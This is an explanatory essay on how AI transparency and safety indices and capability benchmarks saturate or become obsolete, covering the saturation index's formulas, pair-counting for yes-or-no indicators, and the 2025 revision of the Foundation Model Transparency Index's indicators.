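# Revising AI transparency and safety indices as language models advance

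## What transparency and safety indices measure, and how their criteria wear out

Transparency and safety indices for artificial intelligence (AI) score the companies that build AI models. Researchers check each company against a list of criteria, combine the results into a score or grade, and repeat the process at intervals so that readers can see who is improving. Because the technology and the companies change between rounds, a criterion that once separated careful companies from careless ones may stop doing so.

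Most of the models in question are language models, programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing and can therefore answer questions, write code or hold a conversation. OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude are examples. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) uses the wider term "foundation model" for any general-purpose model that other people can adapt to many uses, including image generators. Building a foundation model takes immense amounts of data and computation, but adapting one often takes very little, so thousands of firms and millions of consumers rely on models built by a small number of other companies, the developers. What these developers do and disclose has therefore become a matter of public interest.

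### Capability, safety and company practice

An AI assessment can measure what a model can do, how safely it behaves, or how its maker conducts itself. News reports and company announcements often don't distinguish between these, which causes a lot of confusion about indices.

A capability benchmark measures what a model can do, using a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for marking the answers. HumanEval, a well-known example, is a set of short programming problems. Every model gets the same test, its marks add up to one score, and a public leaderboard often ranks the models. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that these benchmarks developed alongside the effort to maximise capability, and a higher score simply means a better model.

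Makers of safety benchmarks typically compile requests for dangerous information or illegal advice, give them to a model, and judge each reply safe or unsafe, often using a second program. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), researchers have generally equated safety with refusing such requests, though some now also give credit for a helpful explanation of the refusal. What counts as better is less obvious for safety than for programming. Yu and colleagues compare GPT-5 with GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. GPT-5 is more knowledgeable and coherent, but one may judge it less safe because it could help design a weapon and GPT-2 could not. Safety benchmarks may therefore measure different things, either how a model responds when someone asks for help with harm or how much harm it could enable if it helped.

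There is also evidence that safety benchmarks do not measure one common thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, compared how tests with the same label rank models. It used rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests rank the models identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Capability tests with the same label agreed fairly consistently, but the correlations were often near zero or negative for tests labelled as measuring refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content.

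*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a similar result for agents (models that carry out tasks with tools). The same 18 models ranked in a different order on each of three agent-safety benchmarks. In R-Judge, one of the three, models judge whether an agent's conduct was safe. A program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models that gave usable answers. The study's models date from 2024 and 2025, so their rankings are of limited interest now, but the flaw in the scoring rule does not depend on which models are tested.

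Bommasani and colleagues describe an index as a way of scoring something complex, such as transparency, by adding up many small things that one can check directly. The method comes from the social sciences, where the best-known example is probably the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries. Bommasani and colleagues also compare indices to benchmarks, since both produce public scores that are supposed to encourage improvement. An index of company practice, however, measures the company. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues for measuring companies because they make the decisions that shape the technology, whereas most measurement in AI concentrates on the technology itself.

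Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. It scores major developers on 100 indicators of what each company discloses about how it built its flagship model, the model itself and how people use it. The index's public page is Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026) twice a year. A panel of outside experts grades companies from A to F in six areas of safety practice, using evidence that the institute gathers under 37 indicators.

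Neither index certifies that a model is safe. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) makes this point about the safety index and describes its grades as more useful for judging a vendor's governance than for choosing a product. The transparency index measures safety even less directly. One of its current indicators concerns whether the developer evaluates its model's risks before release and publishes the results. Under that wording, the point depends on evaluating and publishing, regardless of how safe the model turns out to be.

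Four of the 37 indicators in the AI Safety Index, however, are themselves safety benchmarks or collections of them, such as Stanford's HELM Safety, so a company's grade depends partly on how its models perform. Other indicators concern disclosure, such as whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its model. The single letter grade therefore combines model behaviour, company conduct and openness.

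### Indicators, and what can go wrong with them

A town that inspects its restaurants every year runs an index of company practice, and the vocabulary is easiest to see there.

An **indicator** is one scored criterion, often a yes-or-no question. A typical indicator in the transparency index is whether the developer discloses how much computation it used to train its model. Wan and colleagues give each indicator a name, a short definition, notes on which practices satisfy it, and an example of an adequate disclosure.

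The notes set the **scoring bar**, which is what a company must do or disclose to earn the point. Inspectors may accept any thermometer or require a written log of daily readings, and this choice will change how many restaurants pass even though the indicator's name stays the same. An **edition** is one published round of an index, like the inspection results for 2026. The first two editions of the transparency index gave a point for any clear description of a model's capabilities, even an incomplete one. Wan and colleagues later judged this bar too low, because a company could meet it with a phrase as empty as "text generation".

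Suppose that after some years every well-run restaurant has a thermometer. That indicator can no longer separate the best restaurants from the merely good ones. If the same happens to most of the indicators on the list, the top restaurants will all score near the maximum and the index won't be able to rank them. This is called **saturation**.

A **floor effect** occurs when everyone scores zero on an indicator, so that it also fails to distinguish between them. This would happen if the inspectors checked whether restaurants publish what they pay their suppliers, and none did. In the first edition of the transparency index, no company scored on 18 of the 100 indicators, including the one on the copyright status of training data.

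**Obsolescence** occurs when a criterion no longer covers what matters. An indicator for whether a restaurant has a separate smoking section becomes pointless once the law bans smoking indoors. Scores on it may still vary, because some restaurants may have kept the old partition and others may not. Saturation and floor effects are visible in a table of scores, but obsolescence is not, so finding it requires knowing how the world has changed.

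### Why they age differently

Capability benchmarks wear out because the test stays fixed while models improve, until scores have no room left to rise. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) applied their own statistical criterion to 60 benchmarks and found nearly half saturated. They add that if a test is valid, saturation may mean that models have mastered the task. The usual remedy for saturation is a harder test.

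As models advance, a safety benchmark can become both saturated and obsolete. Developers train their models to refuse the kinds of request that appear in the tests, so scores can rise toward the ceiling, as they do on programming benchmarks. Meanwhile, more capable models make new harms possible that the tests don't cover. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 covered only risks that their makers had defined in advance, and just two set out to discover wholly unforeseen ones. The combination is arguably worse than either failure alone, because readers can mistake a near-perfect score on old risks for reassurance about current ones. Replacing the benchmark can also change the ranking when no model has changed, if the old and new tests order the same models differently despite sharing a label.

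Transparency scores behave differently again, because a better model doesn't make its developer publish more. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024), the index's second edition, kept all 100 indicators and the standard for meeting each one. For three companies, it assessed the same model as the first edition had about six months earlier. Two of these were AI21 Labs, which gained 50 points, and OpenAI, which gained one. The gains can't have come from the models, but some of the increase may have come from a change in procedure, since companies now submitted their own reports and the researchers no longer searched the internet for public information.

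Developers can disclose less as their models become more capable. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it said in the technical report that it would not disclose the model's size, the hardware, the training computation or how the dataset was constructed.

Advances in language models can make a transparency indicator less informative without pushing scores toward the maximum, because they change what there is to disclose. For example, an indicator on the sources of a model's training data might date from when developers took most of that data from the web. Wan and colleagues describe a shift toward data that developers generate themselves, partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. A company can still earn the point by naming its web sources, but that disclosure now covers a smaller share of what went into the model.

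Transparency indicators can also saturate if companies copy their competitors' disclosures, if a law requires all of them to publish the same facts, or if the criteria are so loose that a vague sentence meets them. Bommasani and colleagues warned in 2023 that companies might treat transparency as a game and publish information that earns credit but reveals little.

Floors also depend on company decisions. The number of indicators that no company met fell from 18 in 2023 to four in the 2024 edition, which covered more companies. A floor can disappear as soon as one developer decides to publish, or it can last indefinitely. On a capability benchmark, by contrast, one would normally expect better models to raise the floor eventually.

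### The choice between relevance and comparability

An index's organizers can respond to all this by leaving the criteria unchanged, so that scores from different years can be compared. That was the stated reason for keeping every indicator in the 2024 transparency index. The Future of Life Institute gives a similar reason for keeping its list "largely stable". Of the 37 indicators in its summer 2026 edition, 35 come from the previous edition, and the two additions concern safety incidents and military use. However, a fixed list continues to reflect the concerns of the year it was written.

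Or they can revise the list, as the transparency index did extensively in 2025. The scores are then relevant to current questions again, but the revision creates what statisticians call a break in series, so readers can no longer compare the new scores directly with earlier ones.

A little arithmetic shows what gets lost. Let *K* be the points a company earns on the indicators that stay, *D* its points on the indicators that the researchers drop, and *N* its points on the new ones. The change in its total from the first edition to the second is then

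(*K*₂ − *K*₁) + (*N*₂ − *D*₁).

The first bracket is a real change in the company's record, provided the scoring thresholds have not changed. The second subtracts scores on one set of questions from scores on another. Suppose a company scores 60 out of 100, with 40 points from indicators that stay and 20 from indicators that are then dropped. In the next edition it earns the same 40 points but only 10 on the replacements, so its total falls to 50. A newspaper could report that the company has become less transparent, but the two totals do not show whether it withdrew no information or withdrew a great deal on the topics that the researchers dropped.

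In their founding paper of 2023, Bommasani and colleagues proposed using the index to judge whether the industry becomes more or less transparent over time. In the same passage, they committed to adjusting the indicators as the field evolved. Both aims are reasonable, but they conflicted from the start, because changing the indicators makes scores harder to compare over time, while keeping them fixed prevents the index from adapting to the field.

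Older indices have faced the same conflict. The Human Development Index was revised several times in the 1990s and 2000s, largely in response to academic criticism. Bommasani and colleagues observed in 2024 that it remains among the most trusted measures of its kind, even though the changes complicate comparison. Whether readers can still track a country's or company's progress across a revision depends on what the researchers preserved when they made it.

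## How saturation is measured and what causes it

Akhtar and colleagues offer a statistical way to identify capability benchmarks that need replacing. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the best performance observed on it. If the top models are indistinguishable but still well below a ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated.

If five models all score about 99% on a set of arithmetic problems, a sixth can score only slightly higher. If they all score around 60%, they may share a weakness that a new kind of model will overcome, or the test may be too small to reveal real differences between them. Faulty marking can also keep scores down. Akhtar and colleagues mention SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. OpenAI reported that many of the tasks models often failed had tests that rejected correct solutions, so better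 programming alone would not raise scores on those tasks.

Akhtar and colleagues do not treat a benchmark as saturated once models reach human level, partly because human results are often missing or inconsistently measured. Models that pass the human level can also still differ from one another. Chess programs, for example, have beaten the best human players for many years, but some programs still beat others.

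### The saturation index

Suppose that a model answers a fraction *s* of *n* questions correctly. On another set of similar questions it would probably score a little higher or lower, and the standard error estimates the typical size of that luck. Akhtar and colleagues calculate it as

SE(*s*) ≈ √[ *s*(1 − *s*) / *n*^α ]

With α = 1 this is the textbook formula. They normally set α to 0.5, which replaces the number of questions with its square root, so 1,000 questions count as only about 32. They do this because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and under the textbook formula the very large ones would hardly ever count as saturated because their errors would be so small.

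They then take the best score, *s*₁, and the fifth best, *s*₅, and divide the gap by its own standard error:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √[ SE(*s*₁)² + SE(*s*₅)² ]

An *R* of 2 means that the gap is twice its standard error. The saturation index is

*S* = exp(−*R*²)

The saturation index equals 1 when the top five models are exactly tied and falls toward 0 as the gap between them grows. Akhtar and colleagues sort the values into five bins: very low (below 0.01), low (up to 0.3), moderate (up to 0.7), high (up to 0.9) and very high.

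Take an invented benchmark with 1,000 questions, a top score of 0.95 and a fifth score of 0.93. The result depends heavily on α:

| α | Questions counted | Standard error of the gap | *R* | *S* | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.336 | 0.06 | 0.996 | very high |
| 0.5 | 32 | 0.060 | 0.34 | 0.89 | high |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.011 | 1.88 | 0.03 | low |

The models and the test are the same in every row. Raising α from 0.5 to 1 multiplies *R*² by the square root of *n*, about 32 here, which lowers the exponential from 0.89 to 0.03.

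This explains an odd pattern in the study's robustness checks. When Akhtar and colleagues changed α from 0.5 to 1, the ranking of benchmarks from most to least saturated hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same bin. Changing α to 0 gave a correlation of 0.88, with 23% in the same bin. If all the benchmarks had the same number of questions, changing α would multiply every *R*² by the same factor, so every value of *S* would change but the order would not. Real benchmarks differ in size, so the order shifts somewhat. When they used the third-best score instead of the fifth, the correlation was 0.92 and 48% of the benchmarks stayed in the same bin, since the third-best score is usually closer to the top score and the gap shrinks on most benchmarks.

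A claim that one benchmark is more saturated than another is therefore more reliable than a count of saturated benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues say that the bins are summaries rather than strict thresholds, and that most benchmarks that moved went to a neighbouring bin, but the "nearly half" figure still comes from counting benchmarks by bin.

The bins for saturation are also strict. Akhtar and colleagues test whether top models are alike by the usual 95% standard, under which two scores are indistinguishable if *R* is below 1.96. The last row of the table has an *R* of 1.88, which meets that standard, yet its saturation is classed as low. A benchmark needs an *R* below about 0.6 to reach the "high" bin.

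The choice of α = 0.5 has no statistical derivation, but inflating the standard error is probably a step in the right direction. The textbook formula covers only the chance involved in which questions are on the test, and other sources of noise don't shrink as a test gets longer. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites an experiment in which changing only the prompt's format moved GPT-3.5's accuracy by a median of 6.4 points across 53 tasks. Newer models may be less sensitive, but the top five models on a leaderboard are often closer together than that. The survey also cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

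### Alike, but not always at the ceiling

A more serious problem is that the index measures only whether the top models score alike. Akhtar and colleagues estimate the ceiling as the best observed score, so the best model is at the ceiling by definition, whether it scores 99% or 40%.

Two of their own cases show the effect. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and *S* is 0.92. On LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace the questions, the top models scored only about 79%, yet *S* is 0.99. Akhtar and colleagues recognize that LiveBench has stagnated and that models have not completed the task, but the index doesn't show this. The formula even rates scores near 50% as more saturated than higher scores with the same gap, which is backwards. This happens because luck has the most influence on scores near 50%, so a given gap counts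 for less there. If the two scores in the invented example were 0.50 and 0.48, *S* would rise from 0.89 to 0.98.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the same index to benchmarks grouped by type of task. The mathematics benchmarks with high index values all had nearly perfect top scores. Most of the writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, yet all but one of these still had high index values. Majumdar's explanation is that on some tasks no model, however capable, could score 100%, because what counts as a good answer depends on the reader's taste or other facts not in the prompt.

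That would make low-scoring clusters permanent on some tests and temporary on others. This is plausible, but unreliable marking on the writing benchmarks would produce much the same pattern. In either case, an organizer should look at the scores before deciding what to do. A harder test is a sensible replacement for MATH-500, but it would not help much on a writing test where five good models are tied at 70% because judges disagree.

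### What goes with saturation

Akhtar and colleagues collected benchmarks from 61 reports by large AI developers and from widely cited papers, then kept the 60 that were text-only and had clear scoring and reasonably current leaderboards. Of these, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, including 14 with an index of at least 0.9. Under the stricter definition, some of the 29, such as LiveBench, have stagnated but are not saturated. The paper's leaderboards include models from 2025, so the standing of particular benchmarks has probably changed since.

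Twenty-three researchers recorded the properties of each benchmark, such as its age, size, language and method of construction. Age and the number of test questions were most consistently associated with how high the index was.

In the raw data, saturation was only weakly related to age. Even among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years. The mean index rose from 0.51 to 0.60, but the trend was not statistically significant. Age was a stronger predictor in a joint statistical model that included the other properties, and the paper's discussion calls it the strongest factor. Ulurmak and Kurban more cautiously treat the same figures as suggestive, but not as evidence of a law of benchmark ageing, which seems fair.

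Larger tests were less saturated, as expected, since more questions make small differences visible. But part of this association comes from the formula for *S*, which includes the number of questions. If two benchmarks have identical top scores, the larger one always has the lower index. The finding is therefore not independent evidence that large tests last longer.

Safety testing provides better evidence on test size. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) simulated comparisons between two models, one of which gave harmful answers half as often as the other. If the worse model gave them 1% of the time, a test the size of HarmBench, a widely cited safety benchmark with 400 prompts, would detect the difference about 19% of the time. The largest of the eight tests, with 2,100 prompts, would detect it 59% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts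 per model. If the worse model gave harmful answers 8% of the time, half of the eight tests would be large enough to reach 80%. A safety test of fixed size therefore gets worse at comparing models as they get safer, even if its prompts remain relevant.

Several safeguards that benchmark designers rely on showed no clear effect in the study by Akhtar and colleagues:

- Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones.
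- Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.
- Benchmarks with varied wording did not differ significantly from those that reuse a template.

Akhtar and colleagues found no detectable protection against saturation from keeping test questions private, which is supposed to stop models from learning the answers during training. They say that their data reject the hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to show whether secrecy works. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the saturation rate among private benchmarks in general would run from about 7% to 93%, which is compatible with secrecy being very effective or useless.

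### What a snapshot cannot show

Akhtar and colleagues suggest that benchmarks saturate because developers repeatedly tune their models against a fixed target, and because tests of limited size can't detect small gains. They acknowledge that their analysis does not identify the cause. An old benchmark has had more time to leak into training data, but it was also built when models were weaker, so its questions are probably easier. Either would produce high scores today, and a benchmark's age doesn't show which is responsible. Benchmarks with documented quality problems were also more saturated, but they were about 20 months older, so researchers may simply have spent longer looking for faults in them.

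The choice of benchmarks also complicates measurement, because tests that everyone has abandoned seldom have current leaderboards. Developers also choose which results to publish. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MATH-500 or on MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge. If a leaderboard omits the strongest models, its top five scores are not those of the five strongest models.

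*Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) objects that comparing leaderboard scores does not reveal what in the dataset causes saturation. For example, models can get some multiple-choice questions right from superficial patterns in the wording, and a benchmark full of such questions would saturate without any model having mastered its subject. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) points out that Akhtar and colleagues examined answer format, access, size and age, but not how the score is constructed. It reports that neighbouring agents on two leaderboards are statistically tied although, as its title indicates, some tasks remain unsolved.

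Finding a cause requires changing one thing and holding the rest fixed. In an example described by Ulurmak and Kurban, Scale AI wrote a new set of school mathematics problems, GSM1K, to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, an older public set that may have been in models' training data. Some leading models did about equally well on both sets, while certain Phi and Mistral models did noticeably worse on the new one. Exposure to the old problems therefore probably explains part of the high scores of some models, but not of all models. A similar experiment on private test sets would be more informative than adding a few more private sets to a survey.

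### Counting pairs for yes-or-no indicators

The saturation index can't be applied to an index of company practice, because its standard error treats the questions as a random sample from a large supply of similar ones. Researchers choose the indicators in a transparency index deliberately, and a company either publishes how much computation it used for training or it doesn't, so there is no sampling error of that kind. The uncertainty is mostly about whether the researchers judged the disclosure correctly.

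A simpler measure for a yes-or-no indicator is the number of pairs of companies it separates. If an index covers 13 companies, there are 13 × 12 / 2 = 78 pairs. If *k* companies earn the point, the indicator separates each of them from each of the 13 − *k* companies that do not, which makes *k*(13 − *k*) pairs.

| Companies that earn the point | Pairs separated, out of 78 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 |
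| 3 | 30 |
| 6 | 42 |
| 10 | 30 |
| 12 | 12 |
| 13 | 0 |

An indicator that all companies meet, or that none meet, doesn't help rank them. Even the best indicator separates only 42 of the 78 pairs of companies, which is one reason an index needs many indicators. The indicators also need to divide the companies differently, because two indicators that the same six companies meet will separate the same 42 pairs.

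Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, reach a similar result for test questions. In their model, the power of a question to tell models apart is

*d* = φ(θ − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

Here θ is the difficulty of the question and *c* is the capability of the leading models. φ has a single peak where the two are equal, so a question that is far too easy or far too hard contributes little. The last term, *z*, runs from 0 to 1 and represents how predictable the question has become, either because it leaked into training data or because developers have tuned their models to it. Esposito and Zhang assume the shape of φ rather than estimating it from data, so the formula states the idea clearly but is not evidence for it. This assumption is unnecessary for yes-or-no indicators, because the peak in the middle follows from counting.

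The count weights all pairs equally, which can hide saturation at the top. Suppose six companies earn the point, including the five most transparent. The indicator then separates 42 pairs, but none of the ten pairs among the top five. It still distinguishes the top five from most of the other companies, but it no longer helps rank them against each other. An organizer who cares about both distinctions should count the pairs within the top group separately.

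Indicators at the ceiling and at the floor look the same in this count but need different responses. If no company earns the point, the indicator still records a practice that the organizers want and companies have not adopted. Deleting the indicator would remove that demand, and a single company's disclosure would make it separate 12 pairs of companies.

### When saturation is good news

If all 13 companies in the index earn a point, they all follow the practice it rewards, which is a success for an index meant to encourage disclosure. Akhtar and colleagues likewise regard saturation in capability benchmarks as a problem only when it hides differences that still matter.

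This assumes that a vague sentence cannot meet the scoring standard. If one can, the organizers should raise the standard before they count the indicator as a success.

Companies may also stop following a practice that was once universal. They can withdraw information or leave it out for their next model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. If all 13 companies meet an indicator and one then stops publishing the information, the number of separated pairs rises from 0 to 12, all involving that company. If the organizers had dropped the indicator, the scores would not reflect the change. I think checking for backsliding is the best reason to keep a saturated indicator, provided that the check takes little work.

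Keeping many of them, however, can make a weak result look respectable. If 40 of an index's 100 indicators are universal, every company starts with 40 points, and one that earns only a quarter of the remaining 60 scores 55. It would be sensible to publish the universal indicators as a separate list of minimum practices and rank companies on the rest.

Ulurmak and Kurban note that a saturated benchmark may still work as a coarse filter when it can no longer rank the best models reliably. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* distinguishes between using a safety test to compare two models and using it to put an upper limit on how often one model does harm. A test that is too small for the comparison can still be large enough to set the limit. For example, if a model gives no harmful answers to 400 prompts, one can say with 95% confidence that its rate of harmful answers to prompts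 of that kind is below about 0.75%. This limit doesn't apply to other kinds of prompt, so it is less useful if the list of risks is out of date.

A benchmark also works as a filter only if someone keeps running it. When developers stop publishing scores on an old benchmark, outsiders lose the easiest way to notice a decline. According to the study of Indian models, a missing score doesn't prove that a benchmark is saturated, since a company may leave it out to save money or to make its model look better.

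### Recovering information from transcripts

Sometimes the transcripts from an old test contain information that its scores leave out. A transcript records the model's reasoning, its messages and any tools it used while solving a task. Two models may both get the same pass mark even though one reached the right answer directly and the other made several false starts.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tested whether transcripts can reveal how capable a model is once benchmark scores no longer do. The researchers recreated saturation using past models and benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. For each half-year, they counted a question as saturated if the three strongest models of the previous half-year had all answered it correctly. They estimated each new model's actual capability from the remaining, harder questions using item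 response theory, a statistical method that estimates question difficulty and model ability together. They then tried to predict that capability using only transcripts of correct answers to the saturated questions, so differences in correctness could not inform the prediction.

Pairwise judging worked best. In this method, another language model reads two correct transcripts for the same task and picks the one it thinks came from the more capable model. Comparisons between older models, whose capability is already known, are used to convert these preferences into a capability estimate. Over 16 new models, the mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that assigned every new model the older models' average capability. Methods that relied on the length and style of transcripts, or that scored each transcript by itself, had errors between 0.86 and 1.01, and none was significantly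 better than the baseline overall.

The improvement is about fivefold, but the baseline is easy to beat because it assumes no progress. In coding, the study's estimates of average capability rose by about one unit between the models of late 2025 and those of early 2026. A forecast that ignored the transcripts but assumed the usual improvement would have avoided much of the baseline's error. Pairwise judging beat the baseline significantly only in coding and cybersecurity. Its squared error of 0.14 in coding corresponds to a typical error of nearly 0.4 units, while the eight models of early 2026 were spread over about one unit. That is accurate enough to separate a strong model from a weak one, but it will often put models of similar capability in the wrong order.

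Much of the useful information was in the models' reasoning. Removing it from the transcripts raised the error from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science. This is an obstacle because companies usually don't release the reasoning of their closed models. With the reasoning hidden, the method still did better than the baseline in coding on all six closed models the researchers tried, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

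The method failed badly on the first reasoning models, which appeared in the data in early 2025. These models work through a problem at length before answering. When they were judged in mathematics by comparison with models from late 2024, the mean squared error was 6.20, compared with 0.24 for ordinary models of the same period, and the predictions were between 2.1 and 3.0 units too low. Hiding the reasoning text from the judge reduced the error to 3.37, but the difference was not statistically significant. The transcripts were therefore least reliable for a sudden jump in capability, which is when a developer deciding on safeguards would most need a correct estimate.

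## How the Foundation Model Transparency Index rewrote its indicators

The first two editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index used the same 100 indicators. For the third, in December 2025, Wan and colleagues kept only nine unchanged, derived 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones, and wrote the other 55 from scratch. Whether so much change was necessary depends on the old list's faults, of which saturation was only a small part.

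### How a company gets its score

The researchers sort the indicators into three domains. Upstream indicators concern the resources used to build a model, such as data, human labour and computing power. Model indicators concern the model's properties, capabilities and risks and, since 2025, its release. Downstream indicators concern who uses the model, for what purposes and under which rules. The old list had 32 upstream, 33 model and 35 downstream indicators; the new one has 34, 30 and 36. Every indicator is worth one point regardless of importance, so a subject counts for more in the total if the researchers divide it into more indicators.

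A company must state each fact explicitly to earn the point. For example, it has to name the owner of its training hardware, even if it considers the answer obvious. The index gives no half points and has no "not applicable" option, although Bommasani and colleagues reported in 2024 that some companies had requested one that year because of their business models.

In 2025, two members of the team independently scored each of the 13 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. The team then sent every company its scored report, including the six that had not submitted their own. Companies had a week to send a first reply, and many followed it with long email exchanges and meetings. On average, a company clarified, corrected or updated its disclosures on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.7 points, nearly a quarter of the average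 final score. A company's total therefore partly reflects how much work it put into its reply.

### Was the old list saturated?

Bommasani and colleagues left the list unchanged in the 2024 paper to allow comparison, but gave three reasons why they might revise it later. Companies had misread some indicators, so it might help to split these into clearer ones. Most companies met many of the indicators, which might call for higher thresholds or new questions. The field was also changing. For example, interest was growing in the values that developers encode in models, and in reward models, which score a model's answers during training so that it learns to give better ones.

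They also suggested that the wider community might propose indicators through a more open process. Instead, the index's own team designed the new list between January and March 2025, and its advisory board and outside AI researchers reviewed it in March and April. By then the team had other priorities. Several of the 2025 definitions concern synthetic data or agents, but none mentions reward models.

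The claim of saturation needs checking against the 2024 edition's scores. The best of the 14 developers scored 85 out of 100, and the average was 58. At least one developer earned the point on 96 of the 100 indicators, and more than one did on 89. The figure of 96 shows that nearly all of these disclosures are possible, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

The lowest-scoring developer, Adept, earned 33 points, so every developer can have met at most 33 of the same 100 indicators. No developer met four of the others, which leaves at least 63 that some developers met and others did not. There was also a large gap between the top three developers, which scored above about 72, and the other 11, which scored below 65, so the index was not saturated.

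However, parts of the list no longer helped much in comparing companies because average scores were very high or very low. Companies averaged 93% on the user interface and 89% on both capabilities and basic facts about the model, but 15% on the model's impact and 7% on access to the training data.

Scores in the model and downstream domains also clustered, though they were not especially high. They averaged 61% and 65%, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points in each, compared with 8.8 points upstream. Developers therefore differed mostly in what they revealed about data, labour and computation. Scores in the other two domains seem to have stalled rather than neared the maximum.

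Lenient marking probably explains some of the high averages. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that they had usually rounded half-points up and read companies' documents with deference. They suggested that they might round down in future editions.

### Splitting and merging

Some seemingly minor changes to old indicators can considerably alter a company's score. Under the old list, a developer earned the point on computation by publishing one figure and making clear whether it covered a single training run or further experiments as well. The new list has one indicator for the final training run and another for the total including experiments.

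The team also merged indicators. It replaced five separate ones, for a model's input types, output types, components, size and architecture, with a single indicator for whether the developer discloses all of these basic properties.

Suppose a company publishes the computation for its final training run and every basic property except the model's size. It earns five of the six points available for these facts on the old list, but only one of three on the new list. Size is one of the facts that companies are most reluctant to reveal, as OpenAI's report on GPT-4 showed. In 2025, six of the 13 companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points in the subdomain that contains the merged indicator.

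The new list likewise combines three data labour indicators (wages, location and labour protections) into one. A company that discloses where its data workers live and how it protects them, but not what it pays them, can therefore no longer score two points out of three.

Some indicators also changed while keeping their names. Twelve names appear in both lists, but Wan and colleagues count only nine indicators as kept, so at least three of the twelve must have changed. For example, the indicator for whether outsiders can reproduce a developer's capability evaluations now has a much stricter standard.

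### The six design choices

Wan and colleagues attribute their changes to six design choices. For each choice, the table pairs a new indicator with its direct predecessor in the old list, or with the nearest equivalent if it had none.

| Design choice | What earned the point in 2023 and 2024 | What earns it in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the bar | Any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one | A list of the capabilities that the developer specifically optimized for in post-training |
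| Codifying reproducibility | Public data, or a sufficient description, for repeating the evaluations; standard benchmarks normally qualify | The code and prompts for repeating the evaluations |
| Asking for the top five sources | The named sources of all training data | The five largest public datasets, with separate indicators for other kinds of data |
| Accepting a documented lack of information | The energy used to build the model, to one significant figure | The energy used in the final training run, or a statement that the company lacks the figure and depends on a named party for it |
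| Modernizing | Any steps to augment the data, for instance with synthetic data | The five largest sources of synthetic data, with a separate indicator for their purpose |
| Targeting company practice | How the developer makes release decisions | Whether an internal or external body reviews the model before deployment |

The 2025 revision made points harder to earn in some ways and easier in others. It set higher standards and codified reproducibility, but it also asked for only five sources and accepted a documented lack of information. The team limited the request to five sources because companies had disclosed nothing on several topics.

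### Where the index became stricter

Developers post-train a model after its initial training on a large body of text, for example to make it follow instructions or program better. Seven of the 13 companies listed the capabilities they had optimized for at this stage. Others tended to list what their models did well without making clear whether they had deliberately trained for it.

The revised indicator is stricter, and it now covers what the developer was trying to achieve rather than what the model can do. A company could publish a thorough and accurate account of its model's abilities and still not earn the point. Information about the developer's aims is arguably more useful, since outsiders can test a model's abilities themselves but usually can't find out what its developer trained it for.

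The new reproducibility standard is easier to justify, because a model's score depends partly on the exact prompts, and knowing which benchmark a company used is often not enough to repeat its result. In 2023, Bommasani and colleagues assumed that evaluations on standard benchmarks were reproducible, and they would accept a justification when an evaluation was not. In 2025, 12 of the 13 companies published capability evaluations, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts.

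The same requirement now applies to evaluations of risks and of mitigations, the measures developers take to reduce those risks. Only IBM met it for risks, and no company met it for mitigations. At least one developer had earned the mitigations point in 2024, under the looser standard, so the drop to zero came from either the revision or the change in the companies covered.

### Where the index became easier

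A developer that gathers text from millions of websites would need an enormous list to name all its sources, and the list might expose it to copyright claims. Naming the five largest is more manageable, and Wan and colleagues were lenient about how companies ranked them. They replaced the old request with five smaller ones by applying the same limit separately to public datasets, licensed data, synthetic data, data that people create for training, and usage data from the company's own products.

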